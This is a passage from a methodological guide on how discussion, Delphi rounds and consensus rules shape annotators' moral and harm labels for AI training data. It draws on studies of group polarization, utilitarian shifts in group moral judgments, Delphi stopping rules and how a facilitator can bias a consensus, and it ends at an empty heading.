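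The person in the middle of a group can hold an extreme view. Navajas and colleagues give the example of a group with ratings of 0, 9 and 10. The average is 6.3, but the middle person's rating is 9. If the group follows this person, it becomes more polarized, because its average moves 2.7 points further from the midpoint.

They conclude that lopsided groups that agree should polarize, and they found that such groups were less likely to depolarize than balanced groups that agreed. One exception is a group with ratings of 4, 5 and 10, which is also lopsided and has the same average of 6.3. Its middle rating is 5, so if the group follows its middle member, it moves 1.3 points towards the midpoint. To predict the direction, a project can check whether the middle rating is further from the midpoint than the average is.

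### What happens without discussion

Some ratings would have changed even if nobody had talked, because people don't always give the same answer twice. To measure this, Navajas and colleagues asked 98 students to rate the four Buenos Aires scenarios twice. Between the ratings, the students answered quiz questions about city populations instead of discussing the scenarios.

Ratings below 5 rose by an average of 0.27 points and ratings above 5 fell by 0.15, so ratings moved somewhat towards the middle without any discussion. Navajas and colleagues then combined the students' answers into imaginary groups of three. The ratings in these groups also moved closer together, slightly more in balanced groups than in lopsided ones. Part of the link between balance and agreement in the real groups may therefore come from unstable ratings instead of mediation.

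Unstable ratings don't fully explain the changes, though. Only 12.8 percent of people with extreme ratings changed them without discussion, compared with 45.5 percent after discussion. The imaginary groups also didn't converge more when the person in the middle was confident, so confident people in the middle seem to influence others only when the group talks.

The control is less helpful for interpreting the near tie between polarization and depolarization. Random variation in people's ratings would by itself move some group averages towards the extremes and others towards the middle, so many of the smaller shifts in each direction may be noise. The students were also younger than the Buenos Aires audience. Their average age was about 20, while most of the audience was over 35, and younger people may have less settled views on some of the scenarios.

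### Predicting the direction from the first private labels

A project that collects private labels first can look at each group's ratings before the group meets. The examples here use a scale from 0 to 10 with a midpoint of 5.

| First private ratings | Average | Likely movement |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 8 (everyone on one side) | 7.3 | Away from the midpoint |
| 1, 2, 8, 9 (two opposing camps) | 5.0 | Each camp towards the other |
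| 2, 5, 10 (spread out, with a moderate in the middle) | 5.7 | Towards the midpoint, especially if the moderate is confident |
| 0, 9, 10 (two near one end, one at the other) | 6.3 | Away from the midpoint, if they agree |

The evidence for the first row is by far the strongest. The second row rests mainly on data from Vinokur and Burnstein's undergraduates, and the last two rest on a single experiment with two-minute conversations. That is enough time to find a compromise but hardly enough to work through a policy, so longer discussions could turn out differently. The item's content also matters, since some moral dilemmas tend to move groups towards utilitarian verdicts whatever their members thought at first.

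These predictions suggest that mixing annotators with different first labels would help a project avoid extreme ratings. Deliberative Polling, a method for consulting the public, takes a similar approach by assigning a random sample of citizens to moderated small groups. However, a mixed group isn't necessarily more accurate. If a comment contains a real threat that a written policy treats as severe, a group that lowers its rating from 8 to 6 has made the label less accurate.

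The five annotators from traditional countries had all called the comment about the Catholic Church harmful. If they met on their own to rate its severity, they would probably settle on a higher number than they had chosen separately. If some of the eight annotators from secular countries joined them, the group would probably choose a lower one. The project can't tell from either number how harmful the comment is, since its choice of who meets partly determines the rating. It should record the make-up of each group along with the label.

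## How groups judge moral dilemmas differently from their members

A group's initial private ratings help predict which way discussion will move it, but the subject may matter too. In several experiments on moral dilemmas, groups were more willing than their members alone to accept harm to one person for the benefit of many. If this utilitarian shift is general, a panel that labels by consensus will be more tolerant of such harm than the same people labelling separately. Other experiments found no shift or the opposite shift.

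### The Munich experiments

Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, had people judge dilemmas alone, then in groups of four or five, then alone again. In every dilemma, someone broke a moral rule and more people benefited as a result. In one, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany. He keeps quiet, which saves a trade deal that creates 10,000 jobs. Participants rated how acceptable the decision was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally), with 4 as morally neutral.

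*Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021), a doctoral thesis that includes the manuscript, describes the first experiment, in which 73 participants in 16 groups first rated 16 dilemmas alone, with 90 seconds for each. The groups then discussed half of the dilemmas face to face, with three minutes to agree on a rating for each. Finally, everyone privately rated all 16 again.

The average first private rating was 3.99, and the average group rating was 4.25. The statistical model's coefficient for this difference was 0.369, which means a group's odds of rating above any given point on the scale are about 1.45 (e^0.369) times those of a person alone. If a person alone has a 50 percent chance of rating above 4, a group has about a 59 percent chance. This shift is modest but large enough to change the label on a borderline item.

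The shift disappeared once people were alone again. Their average final private rating did not differ detectably from their first, and ratings changed no more for the dilemmas they had discussed than for those they hadn't. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about 16 times more likely if discussion made no difference than if it did, which is stronger evidence than failing to find an effect. However, participants had only 30 seconds per dilemma in the last round, so some may have repeated the answer they remembered.

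Keshmirian concludes that members consented to group ratings they didn't personally believe, which would be normative influence. The thesis also reports that a group's average first rating failed to predict its members' final ratings, which Keshmirian treats as further support. That result is puzzling, because even people who ignored the discussion should tend to repeat their own first ratings, which make up the average.

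The second experiment took place by video call, with 70 participants in 15 groups. The average rating rose from 3.87 in private to 4.11 in groups, then fell to 4.01 in the final private round. The rise was statistically significant, but the final private ratings did not differ significantly from either the first private ratings or the group ratings, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the shift faded or partly lasted. The evidence that private verdicts don't follow the group therefore comes mainly from the first experiment. The researchers also chose the eight dilemmas based on the size of their effects in the first experiment, so the replication provides little evidence about dilemmas in general.

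### Does lower stress explain the shift?

Keshmirian and colleagues compared three possible effects of meeting as a group.

| Effect of the group | Group verdict | Later private verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| People want to look trustworthy, so they oppose harm in public | Less utilitarian | Unchanged |
| People reason more carefully when they discuss a case | More utilitarian | More utilitarian |
| People find it less stressful to approve of breaking a rule when they share the decision | More utilitarian | Unchanged |

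The results of the first experiment fit the stress explanation best, although the researchers had not included that explanation in the plan they registered beforehand. To test it, they gave participants in the second experiment a ten-question anxiety survey after each round. Anxiety was lower after the group round than after the first private round, as they expected.

But anxiety was lower still after the final private round. If calmer people give more utilitarian ratings, the final private ratings should have been the highest, but they weren't. Keshmirian suggests that the discussion's calming effect carried over, and acknowledges that the lack of an effect on judgments needs more investigation. Participants may also have relaxed because they had seen the dilemmas before. They all went through the rounds in the same order, and no comparison group rated the dilemmas three times alone.

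### Consequences, norms or readiness to act

Someone who would push a man off a footbridge to save five others may care a great deal about the five lives, care little about the rule against killing, or generally prefer doing something to doing nothing. Their answer to an ordinary dilemma doesn't show which of these explains the choice. The CNI model, which Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues introduced in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, separates these explanations by using four versions of each dilemma. In each version, a moral norm either forbids or requires the act, and the act does either more good than harm or more harm than good. In a dilemma about torture, for example, the choice might be whether to torture a suspect in some versions and whether to stop a colleague from doing so in others.

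The model treats each answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, a person chooses whatever has the better consequences. Otherwise, with probability N, the person follows the norm. If neither consequences nor norms decide the matter, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. When the norm forbids an act that does more good than harm, as on the footbridge, the chance of acting is:

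C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

Suppose people deciding alone have C = 0.2, N = 0.5 and I = 0.5. They act 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 40 percent of the time. Groups might act 50 percent of the time because C has risen to 0.33, or because either N or I has fallen to 0.25. Responses to the other versions show which parameter changed.

| Version of the dilemma | Alone | Group weighs consequences more | Group weighs norms less | Group is readier to act |
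|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids the act, more good than harm | 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Norm forbids the act, more harm than good | 20% | 17% | 30% | 30% |
| Norm requires the act, more good than harm | 80% | 83% | 70% | 90% |
| Norm requires the act, more harm than good | 60% | 50% | 50% | 70% |

A group that weighs consequences more becomes less willing to act when acting does more harm than good, while a group that is just readier to act does so more often in every version of the dilemma.

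*Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* (Rokosz, Białek and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of modelling to compare groups with individuals. Groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but no different in their sensitivity to norms or their reluctance to act. This counts against the stress explanation, which implies that breaking a norm bothers groups less than it bothers individuals. The finding is also more reassuring for a labelling project, because a panel that pays more attention to consequences should also become stricter about acts that do more harm than good.

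The estimates depend on participants seeing the same norms and consequences in each version as the researchers do, and psychologists disagree about how well the model measures what it is meant to. The model also doesn't explain why people would stop paying extra attention to consequences as soon as they are alone. Perhaps "five lives are more than one" is an easy argument to make in a group, and members go along with it without being convinced.

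### Groups that moved the other way

In *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 99 young adults and 84 adolescents in China. Participants first decided alone whether they would push the man off the footbridge, and whether they would pull a lever to divert a trolley from five people to one. They then discussed each dilemma in groups of three and had to reach a unanimous decision. Only one of the 33 adult groups chose to push the man.

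The share of yes answers is likely to change whenever a group combines several yes-or-no answers into one. If 24 percent of people would push, and random groups of three follow their majority, about 15 percent of the groups will push. The table compares the results with this benchmark.

| Share choosing to act | Alone | Expected if groups follow their majority | In groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, footbridge | 24% | 15% | 3% |
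| Adults, lever | 45% | 43% | 35% |
| Adolescents, footbridge | 55% | 57% | 61% |
| Adolescents, lever | 77% | 87% | 85% |

Majority voting could explain the adolescents' results. It could also explain part of the adults' drop on the footbridge dilemma, but probably not all of it. The adults' smaller drop on the lever dilemma was not statistically significant.

The adult groups that refused to push rarely did so on principle. Jiang and colleagues classified the reasons they gave, and 35 percent blamed the five people for standing on the tracks, while 22 percent mentioned legal trouble. Only 13 percent appealed to the equal right to life or another moral principle. Researchers usually call refusing to push the deontological option, but many of these groups seem to have wanted to avoid getting involved. Participants had also invited friends to take part, and people may be reluctant, in front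 of friends, to suggest killing someone.

### Shifts towards the majority and towards compromise

*Compromising on Moral Issues*, a 2025 conference abstract by Germar, reports two preregistered studies that found no utilitarian shift. Participants judged ten dilemmas alone, in groups and alone again. They rated how acceptable the utilitarian and deontological options were, and how far morality required each. In groups, participants rated both options as more acceptable and less required. Germar describes this as agreement on the least common denominator.

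Suppose one member thinks the journalist was right to keep quiet and another thinks he had a duty to speak. They might settle on the view that either choice is acceptable and neither is required. Participants in the Munich experiments judged only whether the utilitarian choice was acceptable, so such a compromise would have looked like a utilitarian shift. But this explanation doesn't fit easily with the modelling study. If groups simply became more permissive, they should have seemed more willing to act in all four versions, but Rokosz and colleagues found no such change.

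Germar also found that group verdicts tended to move further towards the majority's opinion, and that members' later private verdicts changed. This may conflict with the Munich results less than it seems to. If one group persuades its members to move their private ratings from 5 to 6, and another persuades its members to move from 3 to 2, everyone has changed their mind but the average stays at 4. The main Munich analysis relied on averages, so it would miss such changes. Germar's abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how strong the evidence is.

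A group's make-up also affects its verdict. In *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas* (Curseu, Fodor and colleagues, 2020), 221 people decided ten dilemmas alone and then in small groups. Groups were more utilitarian than their average member but less utilitarian than their most utilitarian one. The Munich groups showed the same pattern. In the first experiment they averaged 4.25, while the most utilitarian member of each group averaged 4.76. Groups can therefore shift without taking a more extreme position than any member already held.

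Curseu and colleagues found that groups were less utilitarian when their members' initial views were more fragmented. Dissent over ideas made groups more utilitarian, while members who departed from the group's norms made them less so. Majority influence had no significant effect. This contrasts with Germar's result and with the first Munich experiment, in which groups gave higher ratings if most members had leaned that way in private. Two panels with the same average first rating may therefore reach different group labels if one is more divided.

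Group and private decisions also differ when people make real choices instead of judging imaginary dilemmas. In *Deliberation in group decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe used a group version of the dictator game, in which people decide how to divide money between themselves and others. Some groups were like-minded and others were mixed. Discussion made choices more moderate in every condition, even in groups where everyone had started out selfish, although theories of group polarization predict that such groups will become more extreme. The effect did not persist when participants went back to deciding alone.

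### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What participants decided | Groups compared with individuals | Private verdicts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami | Whether someone else's utilitarian choice was acceptable | More utilitarian | Average unchanged face to face, unclear online |
| Curseu and colleagues | What to do in ten dilemmas | More utilitarian than the average member | Not collected |
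| Jiang and colleagues | Whether they would act themselves | Adults less utilitarian, adolescents similar | Not collected |
| Germar | How acceptable and how required each option was | No utilitarian shift, movement towards the majority | Changed |
| Jachimowicz and Puppe | How to divide money | More moderate | Effect of discussion gone |

The decision rule is the least promising explanation for these differences. The Munich groups and the Chinese groups all had to agree on one answer, yet the Munich adults and the Chinese adults moved in opposite directions. Jachimowicz and Puppe compared a unanimity rule with a median-vote rule, and groups tended to reach unanimous decisions under both.

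The response scale probably matters more. On a rating scale, one member with a strong view can pull a compromise above what the others wanted, as with the annotators who rated a comment 2, 3 and 9. In a yes-or-no decision, the others would probably outvote that member.

The wording of the dilemmas may matter most. Jiang and colleagues point out that their participants had to imagine acting themselves, while those in Munich judged somebody else. Approving of a sacrifice is easier when another person has already made it. The Munich dilemmas also stated that the benefits had followed. Some of the Chinese groups argued that pushing the man might not save anyone, an objection that the Munich wording ruled out.

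Annotators usually judge what someone else has written or done, as the Munich participants did, but they seldom know the outcome. If a chatbot advises a nurse to break a confidentiality rule to protect other patients, the annotators have to guess whether the advice would work. A panel could become more permissive by focusing on the possible benefit, or stricter by focusing on what might go wrong. None of these experiments shows which is more likely. Most comments that annotators label for insults or threats involve no such trade-off.

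### What a group label records

Suppose a chatbot tells a charity worker to lie to donors so that more people receive food. Five annotators privately rate the advice 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 for acceptability on a scale from 1 to 7. After a discussion they agree on 5, but when they rate it again alone, they return to their original ratings. If the project counts any rating above 4 as acceptable, it will label the advice acceptable based on the group's rating, even though only one of the five annotators rated it above 4 alone.

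The group label shows what the five were willing to endorse together, and the final private labels show what each of them believes after hearing the others. If the project wants a considered verdict, it has more reason to use the group label, because it asked for a joint decision. But when most members privately reject that label minutes later, it looks more like a compromise than a conclusion they reached by weighing the reasons. A model trained on such labels could learn to tolerate lies that most annotators consider wrong.

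Some projects use language models in place of human annotators, and groups of models can shift too. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model discuss dilemmas in pairs or threes. When the dilemma involved harming someone directly, all six models they tested rated the harm as more acceptable in groups than alone, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. The human shift seems to come from greater attention to consequences, but the models varied: some became less sensitive to norms, and others became more impartial between strangers and people close to the decision-maker. Groups of Llama 3.3 also grew more favourable to some decisions with the worst overall outcomes, which greater attention to consequences can't explain. A project that lets models confer should compare their group labels with the labels each model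 gives alone, because experiments with people won't predict which labels will change.

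## Running Delphi rounds on contested labels

In the Delphi method, panel members answer alone, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. They don't have to agree, which matters because people who must agree on a rating may accept one they privately reject. The method is unrelated to the AI model Delphi, which predicts moral judgments.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method for questions that experts could only estimate. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) give its purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts" in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. They asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States, according to Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up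 to 360 bombs*. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and the last from 167 to 360, but nobody could check whether the narrower range contained the right number.

The method has four features, although Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, counts the rounds and the feedback as one.

- **Anonymity.** Members don't know who gave which answer, so a dominant person has less influence.
- **Rounds.** Everyone answers the same question more than once.
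- **Controlled feedback.** A facilitator decides what members see between rounds, which keeps out irrelevant talk.
- **Statistical summary.** The facilitator calculates the result from the final answers, usually as a median. Members can go on disagreeing, and every answer still counts.

Dalkey admits that Delphi's systematic procedure makes its results look objective when they may not be. Sackman (1974) went further in *Delphi Assessment*, arguing that nobody should use Delphi until experiments had established its principles and methods. His warning matters even more for moral labels, because there is no answer key to check them against.

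### The procedure for labels

A labelling project can adapt the method in six steps.

1. The project recruits a panel and tells its members how many rounds to expect.
2. Each annotator gives a first private label and a reason, and notes anything that is unclear about the item.
3. The facilitator sends everyone the label distribution and the edited reasons, without names, alongside the annotator's own label.
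4. Each annotator labels the item again, alone, and explains why the label changed or stayed the same.
5. The facilitator repeats steps 3 and 4 until the answers meet a stopping rule that the project set in advance.
6. The project reports the first and final label distributions, the reasons, and how many annotators changed their labels or dropped out.

The median of the final private labels is not a group label, because the annotators never agreed on it.

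Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) followed a similar procedure in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*. They asked 13 experts how to measure privacy in synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones). The experts rated statements on a five-point scale and could add comments. Before each new round, they saw how the whole panel had answered, next to their own previous answer. Everyone completed all three rounds.

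Pilgram and colleagues wanted a technical evaluation, so they recruited only technical specialists and left out patients' representatives and members of ethics committees. A project that collects moral labels can seldom justify such a narrow panel. If no panelist belongs to the group that a comment insults, the choice of panelists may decide the result before the first round.

In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026), Arvan, De Silva and colleagues asked five senior software engineers how hard eight pieces of code were to understand. In each of three anonymous rounds, the engineers summarized what each piece of code did, assessed its difficulty and ranked all eight. Annotators could likewise summarize a comment before labeling it, which would help the facilitator spot misreadings. Ranking may also work well for severity, since two people who mean different things by "7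 out of 10" can still agree on which of two insults is worse.

Arvan and colleagues then treated the engineers' consensus ranking as the "ground truth" for testing other measures. A ranking of insults by five annotators would be a much less reliable standard, because five people from another background might reverse it.

Readers can't tell from the name "Delphi" alone what a panel did. Zacarias, dos Santos and Lago (2025), in *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems*, used a Delphi study to evaluate and refine a theoretical model, which is a different task from rating statements or ranking code. A project therefore needs to describe its own choices, starting with what annotators see between rounds.

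### Nine annotators and a median of 5

Suppose nine annotators rate the comment about the Catholic Church from 0 (harmless) to 10 (extremely harmful). Their first private labels are 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8, 8, 9 and 9. The median is 5, which only one annotator chose.

The interquartile range measures the spread of the middle half of the ratings. The lower quartile is 2, the median of the four lowest ratings, and the upper quartile is 8.5, the median of the four highest, so the interquartile range is 6.5. Some software calculates quartiles differently and would give 6, so the project should choose a formula before it sets a limit on the spread.

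If the facilitator returns only the median, the four annotators with low ratings learn that the median rating is worse than theirs, and the four with high ratings learn that it is milder. This encourages both camps to move toward 5. The table shows what happens if everyone moves halfway to the median after each round.

| Round | Lowest rating | Median | Highest rating | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
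| 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 0.81 |

By the fourth round, the nine annotators seem to agree that the comment is moderately harmful. Eight of them did not think so at first, and the ninth may have chosen 5 because they were unsure. People with firm convictions would probably move less than halfway, but the feedback would still pull them in the same direction.

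In most of his experiments, Dalkey returned the quartiles as well as the median. Annotators can see from quartiles of 2 and 8.5 that the ratings vary widely, but not whether there are two camps. The ratings 0, 2, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10 are scattered across the whole scale, yet they have the same median and quartiles.

A histogram, which shows how many annotators chose each rating or range of ratings, makes the two camps visible. With reasons added, the feedback might look like this:

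| Rating | Annotators | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 4 | The comment attacks an institution for being slow to change, and the policy permits that. |
| 4–6 | 1 | I can't tell what the comment is replying to. |
| 7–10 | 4 | "Disgusting!" expresses contempt for something believers hold sacred. |

An annotator who chose 2 now knows that four colleagues read the same words as contempt for believers, and can check the policy, reconsider the wording or keep the rating. The facilitator can look for the missing context before the next round. If the two camps remain after that, the project has two positions and the reasons for each, which is more useful than a single rating of 5.

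Histograms have the drawback of showing annotators exactly how large the majority is. This does little harm when a panel splits four to four, but when eight annotators disagree with one, the facilitator could send the reasons first and the histogram only after everyone has responded to them.

### Whether the median estimates anything

Dalkey argues for using the median when a question has a right answer, because the median is always at least as close to that answer as half of the group. If a written policy makes 2 the correct rating for the comment, the median of 5 is closer than the four high ratings, and if the policy makes 9 correct, 5 is closer than the four low ones. But a project that treats ratings below 4 as harmless and ratings of 8 or more as severe would put the comment in the wrong category either way.

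The argument doesn't apply if the question has no right answer. Dalkey suggests three ways to check whether a value judgment behaves as if it had one.

- The distribution of answers should have a reasonable shape, and not be flat or U-shaped.
- The answers should converge after feedback.
- Two very similar groups should reach similar judgments, and should move in the same direction after feedback.

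The nine ratings fail the check on shape because they cluster at both ends of the scale. A clash of values could produce this pattern, but so could a vague rule.

Convergence is the weakest of these checks. The nine annotators in the first table all converge on 5, but their ratings contain no evidence that 5 is right. A second panel is a better test, although two panels from the same background can overlook the same things.

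In Dalkey's factual experiments, less accurate students were more likely to change their answers, so convergence could improve the group's median. Nobody can check whether the same is true of moral labels.

The early evidence on values is mixed. Dalkey mentions some evidence that feedback produces very little convergence when people say how they personally feel about a question. If so, a single round could record these opinions just as well as Delphi, and faster.

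Dalkey and Rourke (1971), in *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments*, found much more convergence. Two groups of students at the University of California, Los Angeles, listed values they considered important to higher education and the quality of life, then rated them. Most ratings clustered around a single peak, the different groups' ratings correlated strongly, and the answers converged about as much as factual estimates do. Dalkey and Rourke concluded that Delphi is suitable for value judgments.

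Their conclusion is too broad for contested labels. Students at one university are likely to agree roughly on how much broad values matter. Annotators could all rate respect and free speech as very important and still disagree about the comment about the Church, because the two values conflict there.

### Collecting and editing reasons

Early Delphi exercises asked only some participants for reasons. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a four-questionnaire version in which the facilitator invites people whose answers fall outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider them. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe, 2001) includes a similar request in the standard procedure.

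This rule works badly for the nine annotators. Their interquartile range runs from 2 to 8.5, so only the annotator who chose 1 and the two who chose 9 would have to explain their ratings, and they could avoid doing so by changing their ratings by one point. The annotators at 2 and 8 would explain nothing, although their views are almost the same as those of the annotators at 1 and 9. The facilitator also wouldn't discover that the annotator at 5 lacked context. Asking everyone for a reason in the first round is fairer and more informative.

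Dalkey tested whether sharing reasons makes a panel more accurate and found that it did not. Students estimated facts such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. In one group, students whose answers fell outside the quartiles had to explain them, and everyone then read a summary of the explanations. A control group saw only medians and quartiles.

Dalkey cautioned that his students exchanged only opinions, and that he had not tested what happens when a facilitator returns hard information. Reasons for a moral label can include such information, for example a clause in the policy or the post that the comment answered. The experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues also suggests that reasons can help annotators when a text and a rule together settle the question. Even when reasons change nobody's label, they show what the disagreement is about.

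The facilitator usually has to shorten the reasons and combine some of them. The safest approach is to combine only those that make the same point, and to keep a distinct reason even if just one person gave it. Listing the reasons in random order also helps, because annotators may assume the first is the most important. The facilitator should remove names, and phrases such as "obviously" or "after ten years as a moderator", because they encourage others to defer, but should keep relevant experience. For example, an annotator's report that Catholics in their town hear a phrase in the comment as a threat is evidence about the comment.

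In Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method* (1975), John Ludlow describes a planning exercise on the Great Lakes that let panel members take each other's backgrounds into account without learning names. When someone argued for an earlier or later date than the rest of the panel, the feedback included a number that matched a short biography. In a panel of nine colleagues, however, a biography might easily reveal who wrote the argument.

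### How many rounds, and when to stop

*The Delphi Technique* (1986) reports a six-round experiment in which the groups' decisions became stable after the fourth round. Recent panels are often shorter, and both Pilgram's and Arvan's teams used three rounds. Three seems a reasonable default for contested labels. In the first round, annotators label the item before seeing any feedback. They respond to one another's reasons in the second and address any new reasons in the third. Each round adds a lot of work, since nine annotators with 200 disputed items have to give another 1,800 labels.

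Projects shouldn't add rounds just because the ratings are still getting closer together. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey (1968) found that the spread usually kept shrinking from one round to the next. If feedback alone draws people together, a project can get almost any level of agreement by running enough rounds.

A rule that ends the exercise when the panel agrees has a similar problem. Annotators who hold out can see they are keeping everyone at work, and they can end the exercise by giving in. Anonymity doesn't remove this pressure, because they still know their own answers are preventing agreement.

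Pilgram and colleagues therefore stopped when answers became stable, whether or not the experts agreed. They compared each statement's ratings in successive rounds with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired answers have shifted in one direction. After the third round, no statement showed a significant shift. They measured consensus only after that, using a definition they had set in advance: an interquartile range of at most one point.

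The panel reached a stable consensus in favour of 10 of the 11 statements. The experts agreed that they were uncertain about the other, which proposed a numerical cut-off for a privacy measure. A panel may have the same difficulty deciding when a harmful comment becomes a severe violation, even if its members agree on which comments are worse.

Stopping at stability is sensible, but the Wilcoxon test can miss the kind of change that matters most for a divided panel. Between the first two rounds of the halfway example, four annotators raise their ratings and four lower theirs by similar amounts. These shifts cancel out, so the test shows no significant change and the panel would count as stable, even though eight of the nine annotators changed their ratings and the interquartile range halved. The test also has little power with so few people. Pilgram and colleagues made it stricter because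 they were testing 11 statements, which makes real shifts even harder to detect and lets a panel count as stable sooner.

A labelling project could decide when to stop by counting label changes directly. For example, it could stop when no more than one of the nine annotators changes a label and nobody offers a new reason, or after three rounds at the latest. Items still in dispute then go into the dataset marked as disputed.

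The items and instructions also have to stay the same for rounds to be comparable. Pilgram and colleagues refined their statements between rounds in response to comments. This makes sense when the purpose is to write good recommendations, but some of the agreement may come from the new wording instead of participants changing their minds.

Some versions of Delphi have no separate rounds. Steiner's *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis* discusses how to collect and display answers in real time. This saves waiting, but the project should still collect all the first private labels before it opens the display, so that early answers don't start a cascade.

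### Agreement that the procedure creates

Ratings can appear to converge because annotators drop out. If one of the two annotators who chose 9 leaves, the median of the remaining eight ratings is 4. If both leave, the median is 3, and the comment looks fairly harmless even though nobody has changed their mind.

People with minority views may be especially likely to drop out. In the 1975 collection, Murray Turoff writes that dissenters often leave when an exercise doesn't explore a strong minority view, and that this produces an "artificial" consensus. He draws on experience and gives no figures, but Ludlow's participation records from the Great Lakes exercise show how many participants can drop out overall. The administrator was in contact with 71 people on three panels, but only 40 submitted evaluations in the final round and 29 took part in three or more rounds.

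When someone missed a round, Ludlow reused that person's previous answers. This keeps absences from shifting the median, but it makes absent members look as if they considered the feedback and kept their answers, so the panel seems more stable than it is. It is better to compare the first and final private labels of those who finished, and to report separately how those who dropped out had labelled the item.

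Annotators who stay may also give in to the group because they are tired. A change to exactly the median, with no explanation or one copied from the feedback, is a warning sign. The project can reduce the temptation by giving people fewer items at a time and paying the same for every completed round, whatever their answers.

Whether the annotators count as agreeing can also depend on a definition of agreement that the project chose after seeing the results. Suppose the nine annotators finish with ratings of 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8.

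| Definition of consensus | Result | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75 percent of ratings within 2 points of the median | 8 of 9 (89 percent) | Yes |
| At least 75 percent of ratings on one side of the midpoint | 4 of 9 (44 percent) | No |
| Interquartile range of 2 or less | 3.5 | No |

A project that wanted to report a consensus could choose the definition in the first row, or either of the others if it wanted to show a divided panel. Each definition is defensible, so readers can't detect this manipulation unless the project published its choice beforehand. For moral labels, it helps to include a condition on which side of the scale ratings fall, because people who rate a comment 3 and 7 disagree about whether it is harmful.

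The facilitator can also distort the result less visibly. Turoff lists editing comments, neglecting items and organizing the results among the ways to abuse a Delphi. A facilitator who finds the comment about the Church harmless might summarize four annotators' objection as "Some people disliked the tone". This turns their claim that the comment shows contempt for believers into a complaint about manners, which the other annotators have little reason to take seriously.

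Annotators in an anonymous exercise can tell how the facilitator handled their own reasons, but not anyone else's. They may therefore miss bias, although Turoff believes that participants will notice a biased exercise and be furious. Before each new round, the project should ask annotators whether the summary expresses their points fairly. It should also keep the original reasons so that someone else can compare them with the edited versions.

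### Variants that look for opposing positions

Turoff introduced the Policy Delphi in 1969 for questions that have, in his words, "no experts, only informed advocates and referees". It is meant to give a decision-maker the strongest opposing views and the arguments for them. PH Schwäbisch Gmünd's *Delphi variants*, a guide from a German university of education, also lists an Argumentative Delphi among the versions that don't aim for consensus.

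The six phases of a Policy Delphi fit a dispute about a labelling rule better than a dispute about one comment, so the table applies them to the rule behind the comment about the Church.

| Phase | Example |
|---|---|
| State the issue | Should an insult to a religious institution count as harmful? |
| List the options | Never, always, or only if it also targets believers |
| Record initial positions | Annotators rate each option |
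| Find the reasons for disagreement | Some think such insults hurt believers, while others fear that the rule would suppress criticism |
| Evaluate the reasons | Annotators judge how relevant and convincing each argument is |
| Reconsider the options | Annotators rate each option again |

In principle this takes five rounds, but Turoff says most exercises finish in three or four. The facilitator saves time by preparing the obvious options and letting participants add others. Turoff recommends between ten and fifty participants and suggests using the results to prepare a smaller committee for its decision.

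Turoff also wants the exercise to show whether people disagree because they lack information or because they have different interests. A labelling project can similarly use Delphi rounds to distinguish disagreements caused by missing facts from those caused by different values.

A panel can rate the desirability and feasibility of an option separately. In one Canadian exercise, the federal public works department asked participants about its method of allocating office space, which it based on employees' average salary. Participants proposed alternatives, such as allocating space by the function it serves, and gave each proposal both ratings. Annotators could do the same with labelling rules. For example, someone may think the label should depend on who wrote a comment, but know that annotators will rarely have that information, and so rate the rule as desirable but not very feasible.

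Such examples show that a Policy Delphi can produce options and arguments, but not that it leads to better decisions than asking a few well-informed people to list the options. Its main advantage for moral labels is that it treats lasting disagreement as a result, so the facilitator has less reason to pressure the minority to agree.

The ethical Delphi, which researchers developed in the 2000s for debates about biotechnology, applies a similar idea to moral questions. Experts exchange anonymous views about which ethical issues a technology raises and why they matter, producing a map of those issues instead of a single verdict. A labelling project would benefit most from running one before labelling begins, when it can still add missing considerations to the policy. The panel would need to include people affected by the labels as well as experts, since ethicists might not know how a particular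 insult sounds to its targets.

Neither variant produces a label by itself. If the nine annotators remain divided over the comment about the Church, the project could record that four consider it harmless criticism of an institution, four consider it seriously harmful contempt for believers, and one needs more context. Whoever is responsible for the policy can then choose between the two readings and explain why.

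## Running a live discussion

Annotators who talk directly can ask one another what they meant. They can also defer to whoever speaks first or agree just to finish, and the set-up of the session affects how often this happens. Researchers have seldom varied one feature of a session at a time, so organizers' experience is often the best guide to setting one up.

Much of that experience comes from Deliberative Polling, which brings random samples of citizens together to discuss public policy. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the video platform that Stanford researchers built for it. More than 30,000 people had used the platform by the end of 2025.

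### Who takes part

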